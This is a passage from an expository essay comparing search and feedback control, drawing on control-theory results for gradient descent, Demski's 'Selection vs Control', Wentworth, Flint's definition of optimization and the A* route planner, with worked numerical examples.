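The algorithm also contains an integrator, a component that keeps a running total of the errors. At any point, *x* equals its starting value minus 0.1 times the sum of all the gradients so far. The cruise control described earlier had no integrator, so it settled slightly below 65 mph. A search without an integrator would have the same defect. If it set *x* to −10 times the current gradient, it could settle only at about 2.93, where the gradient is −0.29. A running total keeps its value once the error reaches zero, so gradient descent can stay at exactly 3.

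Ozaslan, Wu and colleagues (2025) make this correspondence exact in *Automated algorithm design for convex optimization problems with linear equality constraints*. The function is the plant, the algorithm is the controller, and the unknown location of the minimum is a constant signal that the controller has to track. They consider strongly convex functions, which curve upward everywhere by at least some minimum amount. They prove that, in a stable loop, the error can vanish for all of these functions only if the algorithm contains an integrator for each direction that the constraints leave free.

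Strong convexity guarantees that the gradient is zero only at the minimum. Many functions lack this property, such as (*x*² − 1)² + 0.3*x*, which has two valleys. Starting from 2 with small steps, gradient descent settles at 0.96, where the function's value is 0.29, although the other valley reaches −0.31 at −1.04. The gradient is the controller's error, and it is zero at 0.96, so the controller has reached its set point in the worse valley. Theorems of this kind apply where a program can measure an error that is zero only at the goal. The visit-tracking rule for Monte Carlo tree search also corrects a measurable gap, but closing that gap does not guarantee that the search has found the best move.

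### What control theory adds to optimization

The likeness to control is probably more than a matter of vocabulary, because it has yielded new results about optimization. One result concerns how fast an algorithm can be. The condition number of a function, *κ*, is the ratio of its greatest curvature to its smallest. A control engineer would treat this range of curvatures as uncertainty about how strongly the plant responds, and would ask, as a standard question, how much of this uncertainty a controller can tolerate.

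Yurii Nesterov proved that, in the worst case, any method that uses only gradients multiplies the error by at least (√*κ* − 1)/(√*κ* + 1) per step. For *κ* = 100 this is 0.82, compared with 0.98 for gradient descent with the best fixed step size. Reducing the error to a thousandth of its initial value therefore takes at least 35 steps at Nesterov's limit and 346 with gradient descent. *Automated algorithm design via Nevanlinna-Pick interpolation* (Ozaslan, Georgiou and Jovanovic, 2025) reports that two groups have recently derived the same limit by control methods. Nesterov's proof used specially constructed problems with infinitely many variables, but the new derivations do not need them.

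The same methods can produce algorithms. Ozaslan and colleagues translate the properties an algorithm should have into requirements on a controller, then solve for a controller that meets them. For problems with linear equality constraints, the number of steps a standard method needs can grow with the product of two condition numbers, one for the function and one for the constraints. With their algorithm, it grows only with the larger of the two, and extra matrix multiplications in each step can further reduce the influence of the constraints. An earlier method had already avoided the product, so their contribution is an adjustable trade-off between the work per step and the number of steps.

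### Following a minimum that moves

In many engineering problems, the function changes while the search is running. Suppose the minimum of the parabola moves by *d* at every step. Each step of gradient descent removes 40% of the gap, and then the minimum's move adds *d*. The gap stops changing when 40% of it equals *d*, so the search stays 2.5*d* behind. This lag persists because the search moves only when the gradient isn't zero, just as the car's throttle stayed open only when the car was below its target speed.

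A second running total removes the lag. The program keeps an estimate *v* of how far the minimum moves per step, and uses the gradient *g* to correct both *x* and *v*:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *x*ₖ − 0.1*g*ₖ + *v*ₖ

*v*ₖ₊₁ = *v*ₖ − 0.01*g*ₖ

The estimate *v* stops changing only when the gradient is zero. At that point, *x* keeps pace with the minimum only if *v* equals *d*. If the program adds this second total when the lag is 0.25 and *v* starts at zero, the lag falls to 0.094 after 10 steps, 0.017 after 20 and 0.003 after 30.

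The two totals together form an internal model of steady motion, meaning that they can generate it without any further error to drive them. They are not enough to track other kinds of motion. If *d* itself grows by *a* at every step, the search ends up 25*a* behind.

In the 1970s, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham established the internal model principle in control theory. A feedback controller must contain a model of the process that generates a disturbance to cancel it completely and keep doing so when the system it controls varies a little. *The Internal Model Principle of Time-Varying Optimization* (Bianchin and Van Scoy, 2024) proves a counterpart for search. A gradient-based algorithm can track a changing optimum with an error that shrinks to zero if and only if it contains a model of how the problem changes. Gradient descent contains only the model of a constant, so its error shrinks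 to zero only if the minimum stays still. An algorithm needs to contain an oscillator to track a minimum that oscillates at the same frequency.

The theorem covers algorithms that run in continuous time, and it has several conditions:

- The function is convex at every moment, and its gradient changes at a limited rate from point to point.
- The problem changes by a smooth, deterministic rule and stays within bounds.
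- Every lasting part of the change affects the gradient, so the algorithm can detect it.
- The algorithm is stable when the problem stands still.

Even then, the guarantee holds only if the search starts close enough to the solution. The algorithm's designer also needs to know the rule by which the problem changes, though not the problem's current state.

A minimum that drifts forever violates the second condition. Bianchin and Van Scoy examine this case separately and find that exact tracking is possible but fragile. If both running totals leak even slightly, the error grows without limit. In the example above, if each total lost 1% of its value at every step, the search would be about 2.3 behind by the time the minimum had moved 1,000.

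These results also show that a search can anticipate, rather than only react, and still be feedback control. The search uses the second running total to predict where the minimum will be at the next step, and that total is a standard part of a feedback controller.

### The structure that convergent algorithms share

*Structure, Analysis, and Synthesis of First-Order Algorithms* (Miller, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) shows that many optimization algorithms are controllers, though their designers mostly did not set out to build controllers. First-order algorithms use gradients, or a generalization of them for functions with corners, but not curvature. The paper proves that any such algorithm that converges on every problem in a broad class must consist of a core followed by an integrator. The core contains whatever distinguishes one algorithm from another. In gradient descent, it just multiplies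 the gradient by minus the step size. In FISTA, a faster method that builds up momentum, the core has a memory of its own.

An algorithm that lacks the required structure will fail even on some simple quadratic function. The proof assumes that the algorithm combines its past points and gradients by a fixed linear rule, and that the problem as a whole is strongly convex with a unique solution. It therefore does not cover methods that change their step size during the run, or simulated annealing, which uses no gradients.

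Miller and colleagues use this result to design algorithms for networks that deliver gradients late. Delay is a common cause of instability in control, and it can stop a search from converging. On the parabola with its minimum at 3, gradient descent with a step size of 0.25 goes from 0 to 3 in a single step. If each gradient arrives one step late, the same rule cycles through 0, 3, 6, 6, 3 and 0 forever. When a network connects the algorithm to the function, the internal model the algorithm needs also depends on the network.

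### Running the same algorithm on a machine

Engineers can connect an optimization algorithm to a physical system, where it is a controller in the ordinary sense. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues, 2021) surveys this method, called feedback optimization. The algorithm adjusts the system's real setting step by step and calculates each gradient from the measured output. The more usual approach is to calculate the best setting from a model and apply it without feedback.

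Suppose the cost of running a machine is 2(*y* − 3)², where *y* is its output, and the model assumes that the output equals the setting *u*. The calculated best setting is then 3, but an unmeasured disturbance adds 0.5 to the output, so the machine produces 3.5. Gradient descent using the measured output settles at *u* = 2.5, which gives an output of 3. This method doesn't require an estimate of the disturbance, but it does require knowing how strongly the output responds to the setting.

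The machine must also respond quickly compared with the speed of the adjustments. Hauswirth and colleagues used gradient descent to minimize (*y*² − 1)², which is lowest at −1 and 1. On the function alone, the algorithm went from their starting point to 1. When they connected it to a simulated system that oscillates before it settles, it went to 1, went to −1, or diverged, depending on the gain. An algorithm that works well as a calculation can therefore make a real machine unstable.

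Extremum seeking, another method in the survey, can find a good setting without a model of how the output responds. The controller oscillates the setting slightly and measures how the cost changes. On the original parabola at *x* = 1.92, raising *x* by 0.1 gives a cost of 1.92 and lowering it by 0.1 gives 2.78. Dividing the difference of −0.864 by the distance of 0.2 between the two points gives −4.32, the same gradient as in the table. An integrator then moves the average setting toward lower cost. Many solar installations use a simple version of this method to find the voltage at which their panels deliver the most power.

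Each oscillation has both functions of dual control, since it moves the machine slightly off its best setting to find out where that setting is. In this case, at least, the controller takes its measurement by comparing two candidates, and the result is its error signal.

By Demski's criteria, gradient descent inside a computer is selection, because only the final answer matters. The same algorithm connected to a machine is control, because every setting it tries affects what the machine produces. The update rule is the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in what the algorithm is connected to. *Towards a Systems Theory of Algorithms* (Dörfler, He and colleagues, 2024), an opinion paper, goes further and argues that researchers should view algorithms in general as dynamical systems that interact with machines, people, databases and other algorithms. It recommends this view because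 of the tools the view makes available.

A controller for a physical system may be unable to measure the error it has to remove. Bianchin and Van Scoy (2025), in *Feedback Optimization of Dynamical Systems in Time-Varying Environments*, give the example of a two-wheeled robot that has to balance upright with a sensor that measures only how fast its tilt is changing. In their simulation, a standard controller that works to bring the sensor's reading to zero leaves the robot leaning. Their own controller uses a model of the robot to estimate the tilt from the readings, then brings that estimate to zero. The robot ends up upright, but only because the model lets the controller work out the error.

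## The case that search and control remain different

In gradient descent, the rule that picks the next candidate is a feedback controller in the strict sense, but that does not make every part of a search a controller. A search also scores and compares candidates, and it usually works on representations, such as moves on an internal board, instead of on the world. People who think search and control differ may have either feature in mind. Scoring and comparing would distinguish a search from the controller that directs it. Working on representations would distinguish only imagined candidates from real actions, which is a weaker result because controllers can use representations too. For example, the controller that kept the two-wheeled robot upright acted on an estimate of the robot's tilt.

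### When evaluation is cheap and when it is expensive

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski first tries to define the distinction more sharply in terms of the quality of feedback. A classical search can evaluate any candidate perfectly, so its only difficulty is the number of candidates, whereas a controller learns the full outcome only when it is too late to act on it.

This suggests a scale that runs from search to control as evaluation takes more resources. If evaluation takes almost no resources, a program can check every candidate and return the best, which is brute force. If it takes too many to be practical, the program cannot filter candidates at all, and has to use whatever else it can find out about the problem to produce a single good candidate. Demski regards this extreme as pure control.

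A small model shows how the balance shifts. Suppose a program has an unlimited supply of candidates with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and learning the value of any one subtracts *c* from its final result. It does best by examining candidates until it finds one with a value of at least 1 − √(2*c*), where the expected improvement from examining another equals *c*. A second program guesses better, so its candidates' values are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and its threshold is 1 − √*c*. Each program's average result after these deductions equals its threshold, unless *c* is so large that the program should take a candidate without examining it.

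| Cost of an evaluation | Result with random candidates | Result with better guesses | Gain from better guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.990 | 0.993 | 0.003 |
| 0.005 | 0.900 | 0.929 | 0.029 |
| 0.02 | 0.800 | 0.859 | 0.059 |
| More than 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.250 |

When evaluating a candidate takes the least computation, the first program examines 100 candidates on average, and guessing well makes almost no difference. When evaluation takes too much computation to be worthwhile for either program, only the quality of the guess matters. Evaluating and guessing are therefore partial substitutes, which is some reason to think they are different abilities. Each can also exist alone, since brute force needs no feedback to direct it and a single unevaluated guess involves no comparison. Between the extremes, a program uses both, and the threshold in the model is itself a rule for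 controlling when to stop.

However, perfect feedback doesn't work as a definition of selection, because it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, estimates each gradient from a small random sample of the data, yet Demski still counts it as selection. The same goes for game-tree search, which cannot measure the quality of a move directly and relies on rough evaluations further down the tree. The program that recorded six wins in ten games with move A also had very imperfect feedback, since a move with a true win rate of 50% would win at least six of ten games 38% of the time. Conversely, a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller.

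### Which results count

Demski's second criterion is whether a choice affects the options for later choices. In selection, every candidate remains available and examining one does not affect how good the others are, whereas in control an earlier choice can change which options are available later and how good they are.

Demski treats the bandit problem as an exception. Past trials do not change a slot machine's average payoff, but he still counts the problem as control because the gambler receives every payoff, good or bad. A selection problem with the same machines would differ only in that the trials would not pay out.

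The criterion works better inside a search. Testing a move doesn't change how good the other moves are, but it uses up one of the remaining simulated games. The criterion therefore separates a search from its controller without referring to anything outside the program.

Some searches consider only small changes to their current candidate, so each step determines what they examine next. Demski does not count these as another exception, because all the candidates are still available and the search merely considers a shorter list of them. He likens this to using a controller inside the search to make it more efficient.

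His third criterion, and his favorite, compares selection to offline algorithms and control to online ones. Only the end result of an offline algorithm matters, while every result along the way matters for an online one. Gradient descent, used offline, may therefore run for millions of steps before it achieves anything. Few engineers would train a neural network while it was serving visitors to a website, because training can make performance much worse for a while before improving it. Demski thinks people often confuse the two in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Researchers developed the field with online learning in mind, but they often use its methods offline to produce a finished program. He was therefore less surprised when simpler optimization methods beat reinforcement learning on some problems.

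The total reward in the metalevel decision process, *m*(*B*) − *cN*, contains both kinds of result. The value of the final choice, *m*(*B*), depends only on where the search finishes, while the penalty for computation, *cN*, grows with every step. The reward therefore separates the goal of the search, a good final choice, from the computation its controller has to economize on. If *c* were zero, only the offline part, *m*(*B*), would remain.

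Demski's counterexample is evolution by natural selection. He thinks it is obviously selection in his sense, but it looks more like an online algorithm because organisms have to survive at every stage. A commenter on *Selection vs Control* compared natural selection with Demski's own description and questioned whether it is a good example of selection. Natural selection does get direct feedback on each organism, but it can only modify organisms that already exist, and how good an organism is depends on earlier results, because other organisms make up much of its environment. It also has no final output. The counterexample depends on the intuition that evolution belongs with simulated annealing, and someone who gives up that intuition can keep the definition.

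### A difference of type

Demski still feels that selection and control are different types of thing, somewhat as a map differs from the territory it represents. When a controller contains a search, the search picks the best option according to its model, but the controller succeeds or fails in the real environment.

A later review of the essay on the *Selection vs Control* page described selection and control as having different type signatures, a programming term meaning that they take different kinds of input and produce different kinds of output. A selector optimizes the values of variables in a model, which may or may not correspond to anything real, while a controller directly optimizes something in its environment and may have no model at all. A thermostat, for example, affects the temperature a few minutes from now without representing it.

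Wolpert and Macready's definition of search makes the distinction more exact. The search as a whole takes a function and returns a point, so it has the type of a selector. The rule inside it has the type of a controller, because it takes the list of points and costs so far and returns the next point to examine. To turn the rule into a search, the program has to apply it repeatedly and then choose which point on the list to return, usually by comparing the costs and picking the best. Gradient descent can skip this comparison and return its last point, which may be why it fits the description as control so well.

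Stated this way, the difference in type holds whether the points are settings in a computer's memory or settings of a real machine, so it doesn't depend on maps.

### Searching a map and searching the territory

John Wentworth nevertheless argued in 2021 that people usually have the map in mind. He distinguishes optimizing over things in a model, as route planners and people making plans do, from optimizing over things in the world, as thermostats, heat-seeking missiles and water flowing downhill do.

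Suppose someone has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that weighs no more than a reference weight. With a balance scale, they can compare each rock with the reference and throw it away if it is heavier. Otherwise they compare it with the best rock so far and keep the heavier of the two. If the reference weighs 7 pounds and the rocks weigh 3, 8, 6, 9 and 5, they keep the 3, throw away the 8, replace the 3 with the 6, and throw away the 9 and the 5.

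Alternatively, they can weigh every rock on an ordinary scale, enter the weights in a spreadsheet, and run the same procedure on the list. The only extra step is to go back to the pile and find the 6-pound rock. This method searches a map (the list) instead of the territory (the pile).

A map has the advantage that one can make it before knowing the question. The spreadsheet can also identify the heaviest rock, or a set of rocks with a given total weight. Even a ranking made with the balance alone can save work, as commenters on Wentworth's essay pointed out. Sorting 1,000 rocks takes at most about 9,000 comparisons. Finding the best match for a new reference weight then takes no more than ten, because each comparison with the middle remaining rock rules out about half of those left. Searching an unsorted pile can take 1,999 comparisons, so in the worst case the ranking saves work from the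 fifth question on.

Searching the territory has the advantage of needing fewer assumptions. The scale may drift, the weights may be too imprecise, or someone may mix up the labels on the rocks, but the person with the balance has to trust only the balance. Feedback controllers often work well with a poor model for the same reason.

If the same algorithm can run either internally or in the real world, where it runs cannot be what makes it a search. *Control vs Selection* (2024) replaces a heat-seeking missile with an imaginary device that can teleport its user to any point in space and back. The user could look for a target by inspecting one place after another. This would be selection, because the user can try any option and return, even though it would all happen in the real world.

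Wentworth replies that the set of options a search chooses from exists only in a model. Evolution has tried only a tiny part of the space of all DNA sequences, which biologists may describe it as searching, and the rest of that space consists of things that might have happened. Some commenters doubted that this distinction is sharp, because a model is also a physical object. For example, a spreadsheet of weights and a row of rocks in order of weight can hold the same ranking.

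Wentworth's distinction therefore separates candidates from the world more clearly than Demski's does, but it doesn't separate a search from its controller. Whoever examines the rocks has to decide which to pick up next, and a program going through the spreadsheet has to make the same decision.

### When the answer is already known

Demski treats control as what remains when evaluation requires too many resources. Another commenter on the essay thought he had this backwards, and that people search when they cannot do control theory.

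The commenter's example is a hot tub at 60°F whose owner wants it at 102°F. The owner doesn't need to try out the countless possible schedules for switching the heater on and off, because none does better than leaving it on while the water is too cold and off when it is too hot. A cook with a new recipe, by contrast, may have to finish the dish to discover that it contains too much of one ingredient. On this view, people need search only until they know how their actions affect the result, after which they can build a controller.

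Someone who knows calculus can find the minimum of the parabola 2(*x* − 3)² in one line by setting its gradient, 4(*x* − 3), to zero, which gives *x* = 3. Gradient descent approaches 3 step by step because it does not solve that equation.

Demski replied that search works best when the situation is well understood. In chess, the rules are known, nothing is random, and neither player has hidden information, yet programs search heavily. Someone who knows little about a situation can neither build an optimal controller nor set up a good search. The commenter answered that searching through simulated outcomes reflects uncertainty about how to do the math, and that a control engineer has already resolved this uncertainty.

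The two positions are compatible because search makes up for missing calculation, while feedback makes up for missing information about the world.

Engineers often combine search and control. The commenter had recently spent about two minutes trying different controller settings until a motor-driven actuator stopped overshooting its target, because the mathematics would have been tedious. Demski similarly observes that people and nature produce controllers by searching. Engineers train a neural network to control a robot by searching through settings of its weights, and evolution produced plants that grow toward the light. The finished controller may not search at all, but it works well because an earlier search compared it with alternatives.

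### Unfamiliar inputs

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), the paper Demski was responding to, counts only systems that search internally as optimizers. A coauthor explained why in a comment on *Selection vs Control*. A selector works by choosing outputs that score well on its objective, so it will still do this when given a very different input. A controller seems more likely to stop working altogether.

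*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a part of the same work, explains that a search tends to do well across many different environments because it works out the best action for each new case individually. A chess program that simulates games from the current position needs only the rules to choose a move, while one that has stored good replies to a million positions has no reply for any other position.

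The argument also applies within a search. In the earlier example of nine points in a line, a feedback rule could go straight from the left end to the best point because each value was a distance. Suppose instead that the values are not distances and run 4, 6, 1, 8, 7, 3, 9, 5, 2 from left to right, with the lowest still the best. The rule reads 4, moves four places to the right, and lands on a 7. A program that compares all nine values still finds the 1, and even one that compares only the two points the rule examined returns the 4 instead of the 7. The rule for choosing which point to examine depended on the values being distances, but comparing them did not. This argument separates a search from the controller that directs it more clearly than the other arguments for a difference do.

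The author who proposed the argument had fairly low confidence in it. A system might behave coherently in a very wide range of situations without selecting anything, and any harm it did would come from its behavior. A distinction based only on behavior would therefore be useful, but the authors had not managed to find one.

Demski agreed that the argument is uncertain and pointed to controllers like his missile, which have a model of the world and an objective within it but calculate their actions by formula. The other author doubted that formulas without search would be enough for complicated tasks, like those of a rocket that must identify a good target for itself and take a path that avoids countermeasures. But the same author noted that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five play complex video games well, though their designers built in no search. Demski asked how sophisticated a calculation can become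 before it counts as search, and neither had an answer.

Chess provides some evidence. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) trained neural networks to choose chess moves without searching. One of the smaller networks reached a rating of 2054 in fast games against other programs. Its rating was only 1539 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. The paper suggests the change was too great for its models. The two ratings come from different games, so the size of the drop is approximate. A direct test of the argument would also need a program that searches using the same network, because that program might also evaluate unfamiliar positions less accurately.

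Other evidence, however, fits the author's suspicion that a system can cope with new situations without selecting among options. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) trained another network, guided by the chess engine Stockfish, to choose moves without search. The tests found compositionality, the ability to combine familiar elements in new ways.

Searching also doesn't guarantee good behavior. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) tested programs that used Monte Carlo tree search in a simple version of Pac-Man. When the search relied on a learned model of the game, more search went with lower scores. The rank correlation was −0.54, where −1 would mean that every increase in search came with a lower score. The correlation was the same in mazes like those used in training and in unfamiliar ones. A selector chooses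 options that score well by its own model, which helps only if the model and the scores are still right. In chess, programmers can guarantee that the model is right by writing in the rules.

### Selected behavior and predicted results

Raymond Douglas, a researcher who studies agency and optimization, drew a related distinction in the 2026 essay *Optimisation*. When something is very good at achieving an outcome, predictions of how to achieve it may guide its behavior, as when a hacker looks for a way into a secure system. Or some process may have selected the behavior because it led to the outcome in the past, as when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic.

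Douglas's term "selective" doesn't mean the same as Demski's "selection". Douglas classes a program that searches a tree of Connect Four moves as predictive, because it works out where each move would lead, while Demski treats the same search as a standard case of selection. Training a network on Atari games by gradient descent is selective for Douglas, and it also counts as selection in Demski's sense if only the finished network matters. Douglas considers AlphaZero a mixture of predictive and selective, because it predicts the results of moves and then trains its network on the games it has played.

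Douglas's distinction has practical consequences similar to those of the argument from unfamiliar inputs. A predictive optimizer can pursue its goals in new situations, as far as its model of the world allows, while selected behavior often generalizes poorly. Evolution favored a taste for rich food when such food was scarce, and that taste now leads people to eat enough ice cream to damage their hearts. Selected behavior can also result from a great deal of optimization without involving much computation itself. For example, the chess network that played without search was optimized during training.

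Commenters disagreed about what counts as selection. One objected that gradient descent isn't selective, because it has no pool of competing candidates to choose among. Another replied that it resembles natural selection in moving through a huge space by small local steps with little or no foresight, and that the possible steps can be seen as competing. A third asked whether prediction is itself internal selection, in which a mind considers several hypotheses and keeps the one that fits best. One reply was that it often is. Another was that a predictive optimizer is defined by having beliefs about the outside world, whatever its other parts do.

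If prediction involves internal selection, Douglas's two categories differ mainly in whether the comparison happens now, within a model, or happened earlier, through trials in the world. This difference is closer to Wentworth's distinction than to Demski's, and it is not relevant to whether a search differs from the controller that directs it.

### Two descriptions of one process

Demski's essay ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object. The definition of selection describes the internal steps by which a process tries options from a space of possibilities and evaluates them in some way. The definition of control concerns only how well the process achieves its results.

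Both selection and control can be analyzed from the inside or the outside. Researchers look at selection from the outside when they measure how well a trained neural network does on new data, because they are treating the whole training run as a single attempt to produce something that works. Decision theorists look at control from the inside when they describe a controller in terms of beliefs, goals and plans, even if it has no separate parts that correspond to these. Demski thinks some systems, such as chess programs, call for both analyses.

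The author who raised the point about unfamiliar inputs agreed with this view. The view roughly matches a distinction Hubinger and colleagues draw between the objective a learned program represents internally and the one its behavior appears to pursue. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) also distinguishes behavioral definitions of goal-directedness from mechanistic ones. It describes common problems with behavioral definitions and recommends studying how goal-directed behavior emerges in simulations.

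Some commenters on Demski's essay went further and said the difference depends on the stance an observer takes toward the system. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's term "intentional stance" means treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals in order to predict its behavior. One commenter observed that the parts of a neural network are not labeled as a world model or a planning algorithm. The same neurons may fit several useful descriptions, some based on goals and search and others on habit. On this view, there is no point in asking exactly when a system starts to search, only in asking when that description improves predictions.

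In 2023 Demski proposed a formal version of the distinction. Suppose Alice observes Bob. She regards him as optimizing some quantity *U* if, on learning which option he chose, she would choose the same one herself to maximize *U*. She is treating him as a selector if *U* depends only on the option, and as a controller if *U* also depends on the state of the world.

The same thermostat can be described as a controller or as a selector. Suppose its sensor is in the hall, but the householder cares about the bedroom. Given the current reading, there is an 80% chance that the bedroom is too cold. The right furnace setting is worth 1 and the wrong one is worth 0. As a controller, the thermostat has a goal for the bedroom and a belief that the bedroom is probably too cold. As a selector, it has two options, "on" with a score of 0.8 and "off" with a score of 0.2, and it picks the higher. The selector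 description does not mention the bedroom because the scores already include the belief. If someone opens the bedroom window and the chance rises to 95%, only the belief changes in the controller description, but the selector description needs a new set of scores. Demski expects that the controller description will often be simpler for things that are good at controlling.

An observer can't describe a system in just any way, because a description of its inside can be wrong. The program with moves A, B and C stores a tally for each move. If someone changed C's tally to nine wins in ten games, the program would play C. An ordinary thermostat compares one temperature with one set point and stores no score for "off" that anyone could raise. An observer can still describe it as choosing the better of two options, but the scores are then only in the description.

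## Which searches meet the definition of a feedback controller

If it is wrong to describe a thermostat as a search, it may be equally wrong to describe a search as a feedback controller. That depends on what a feedback controller has to do. Four requirements, added one at a time, give four definitions, each at least as strict as the one before:

1. Each step depends on the results of earlier steps.
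2. Each step has a cost that the process cannot recover.
3. The process measures an error whose target value is known in advance.
4. The process recovers when something disturbs its state.

A thermostat meets all four conditions. The gas valve responds to the latest temperature reading, burning gas is irreversible, and the target error is zero. If someone opens a window for ten minutes, the room returns to 65°F afterward.

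Everything that runs on a computer meets the requirement about resource use, since every computation takes time. That requirement is still part of Demski's reason for treating the choice of what to evaluate next as control. Searches differ most in whether they meet the last two requirements.

### Recovering from a disturbance

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint made recovery from disturbance the defining feature of optimization in general. An optimizing system tends to move from any of a broad set of configurations, its basin of attraction, into a much smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies, and so does a team of builders who replace a wall that someone removed overnight. A satellite does not, because a push puts it into a new orbit and it does not tend to return to the old one.

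The definition also separates two of Demski's cases, the plant and the bottle cap. A tree that loses a branch keeps growing toward its full size, but a bottle cap does nothing to bring back a water molecule that has escaped.

Flint's main computational example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent. It minimizes (*x*² − 2)², whose gradient is 4*x*(*x*² − 2). The program starts with an estimate of 1 and a step size of 0.001, and it stops when the gradient is within 10⁻⁸ of zero. At the start the gradient is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004.

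Suppose the estimate has reached 1.41 and someone overwrites it with 3, using a debugger (a tool for inspecting and changing a running program). The gradient at 3 is 84, so the next estimate is 2.916, and later estimates fall to 1.41421356. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone changed an important variable during a run.

Flint writes that the starting estimate can be any number at all. The arithmetic shows that this is too generous:

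| Estimate after the change | What the program does next |
|---|---|
| 3 | Returns to 1.414 |
| −1 | Goes to −1.414, the other square root of 2 |
| 0 | Finds a gradient of zero, stops and returns 0 |
| 30 | Jumps to −78, then to 1,802, and never settles |

The function has a peak at 0, between its two valleys, so the gradient is zero there too. The failure at 30 is the same instability that too large a step size caused on the parabola earlier. *How Does Gradient Descent Work?* (Cohen, 2026) traces such oscillation to curvature that is too high. The curvature of Flint's function is 16 at the square root of 2 and more than 10,000 at 30, so a step size that works near the answer is far too large further away. Flint does say that every basin has a rim, beyond which the system no longer moves toward its target.

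The program also recovers only from disturbances to certain parts of the system. If the 2 in the gradient formula is changed to a 3, the program settles at the square root of 3. If the sign of the step size is reversed at the start, it climbs to the peak at 0. Similarly, the thermostat corrects for an open window but not for a guest who turns the dial. Flint therefore measures robustness by how many aspects of a system one can disturb, and by how much, and still have it recover.

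A process can recover from a disturbance without using feedback. One commenter on Flint's essay described a program that repeatedly sets a variable to 0. The program undoes any change to that variable, however large, without measuring anything. Recovery is evidence of feedback control only in a process that also meets the other requirements.

### Optimizers that do not iterate

Another commenter's biggest objection was that Flint's definition requires optimization to happen over time. A program could minimize a convex function by differentiating it symbolically and solving for the point where the gradient is zero. It would be optimizing, but it would not move step by step from a poor candidate to a good one, so there would be no path to disturb.

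Flint called the case fascinating but asked why the need for time was an objection. The commenter answered that people usually state an optimization problem as finding the *x* that minimizes some quantity, with no mention of time, so it would be surprising if the definition of solving one had to involve time.

The exchange also covered algebraic methods that contain a loop, such as one that uses the quadratic formula and computes its square root iteratively. The commenter pointed out that such a loop solves a smaller problem with its own objective. For Flint's function, setting 4*x*(*x*² − 2) to zero gives the solutions 0, √2 and −√2. To choose among them, a program has to compare the function's values there, which are 4, 0 and 0. It then has to compute √2 as a decimal, perhaps with Flint's own loop. That loop corrects only errors in the digits, so a mistake in choosing among the three solutions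 would remain.

This solver generates candidates, evaluates them and returns one of the best, so it is a search, although a very short one. No result affects which candidate it examines next. A third commenter treated direct solution as a separate kind of optimization, alongside selection and control, because it relies entirely on a model of the problem instead of iteration. Feedback is unnecessary when a program can check every candidate, or when someone has already worked out the mathematics.

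### A wrong distance in a route planner

A\* also starts with a model of the problem, usually a map, and explores it step by step. For each place it has reached but not yet explored from, it stores the distance traveled so far and an estimate of the distance remaining, such as the straight-line distance. It then continues from the place with the lowest sum. If the estimates are never too high, the first complete route it selects is the shortest.

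Suppose a driver can reach the airport by a bridge 2 km from home or a tunnel 3 km from home.

| Place | Distance so far | Straight line to the airport | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 2 km | 3 km | 5 km |
| Tunnel | 3 km | 4 km | 7 km |

A\* continues from the bridge and finds that the road from there to the airport is 4 km long, for a total of 6 km. No route through the tunnel can be shorter than 7 km, so A\* returns the route over the bridge without exploring the tunnel.

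Now suppose someone changes the stored distance to the bridge from 2 km to 9 km just after A\* records it. The sum for the bridge becomes 12 km, so A\* continues from the tunnel instead. The road from there is 5 km long, which gives a route of 8 km. Since 8 is less than 12, A\* returns this route and stops, even though the route over the bridge is actually shorter.

A\* doesn't measure the road to the bridge again. It would replace the false figure only if it found another road to the bridge, and then it would store the length of that road, not the original 2 km. If someone had instead changed the 2 to a 1, A\* would have returned the right route but given its length incorrectly as 5 km.

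Gradient descent recovers from a disturbance because it stores only its current position and takes a fresh measurement there. A disturbance within the basin only gives it a new starting point. A reviewer of *The ground of optimization* argued similarly that the clause about disturbances in Flint's definition is redundant, because a system disturbed within its basin must still tend toward the target. The state of A\*, by contrast, is a record of measurements that it does not repeat. Very few of the records that could be put in its memory would match the map.

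A navigation device could rerun A\* every few seconds, reading the distances from the map each time. A false distance would then affect only one run, and a driver who missed a turn would soon get a new route. The loop around the search would let the device recover from both disturbances, even though the search itself is unchanged.

### Seven searches compared

The table shows which of the four requirements each of seven methods meets. Exhaustive enumeration examines every candidate in a fixed order, and random sampling draws candidates regardless of earlier results. Both keep the best candidate found so far. The last method is a myopic search that chooses computations by their value of information and stops when no single computation is worth the resources it uses.

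| Method | Steps depend on results | Cost cannot be recovered | Error with a known target | Recovers when disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive enumeration | No | Yes | No | No |
| Random sampling | No | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| A\* | Yes | Yes | In part | Rarely |
| Gradient descent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, within its basin |
| UCT | Yes | Yes | No | Slowly |
| Visit-tracking rule | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes, for visit counts |
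| Value of information with stopping | Yes | Yes | In part | Only until it stops |

Random sampling can recover from some disturbances without steering. If someone deletes the best candidate found so far, random sampling may draw it again, but enumeration won't because it never revisits a candidate. Neither method recovers if someone gives a poor candidate a false score that no candidate's true score can beat.

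The entry for an error in A\* is "in part" because only one of the two quantities it uses has a known target. *Searching for Search* (2022) describes the goal in A\* as a location from which the program calculates its distance estimates. The estimate should be zero at the goal, so zero is a set point like the thermostat's. But A\* uses the sum of the estimate and the distance so far to select where to search next, and the value this sum should have at the goal can't be specified in advance because it is the length of the shortest route.

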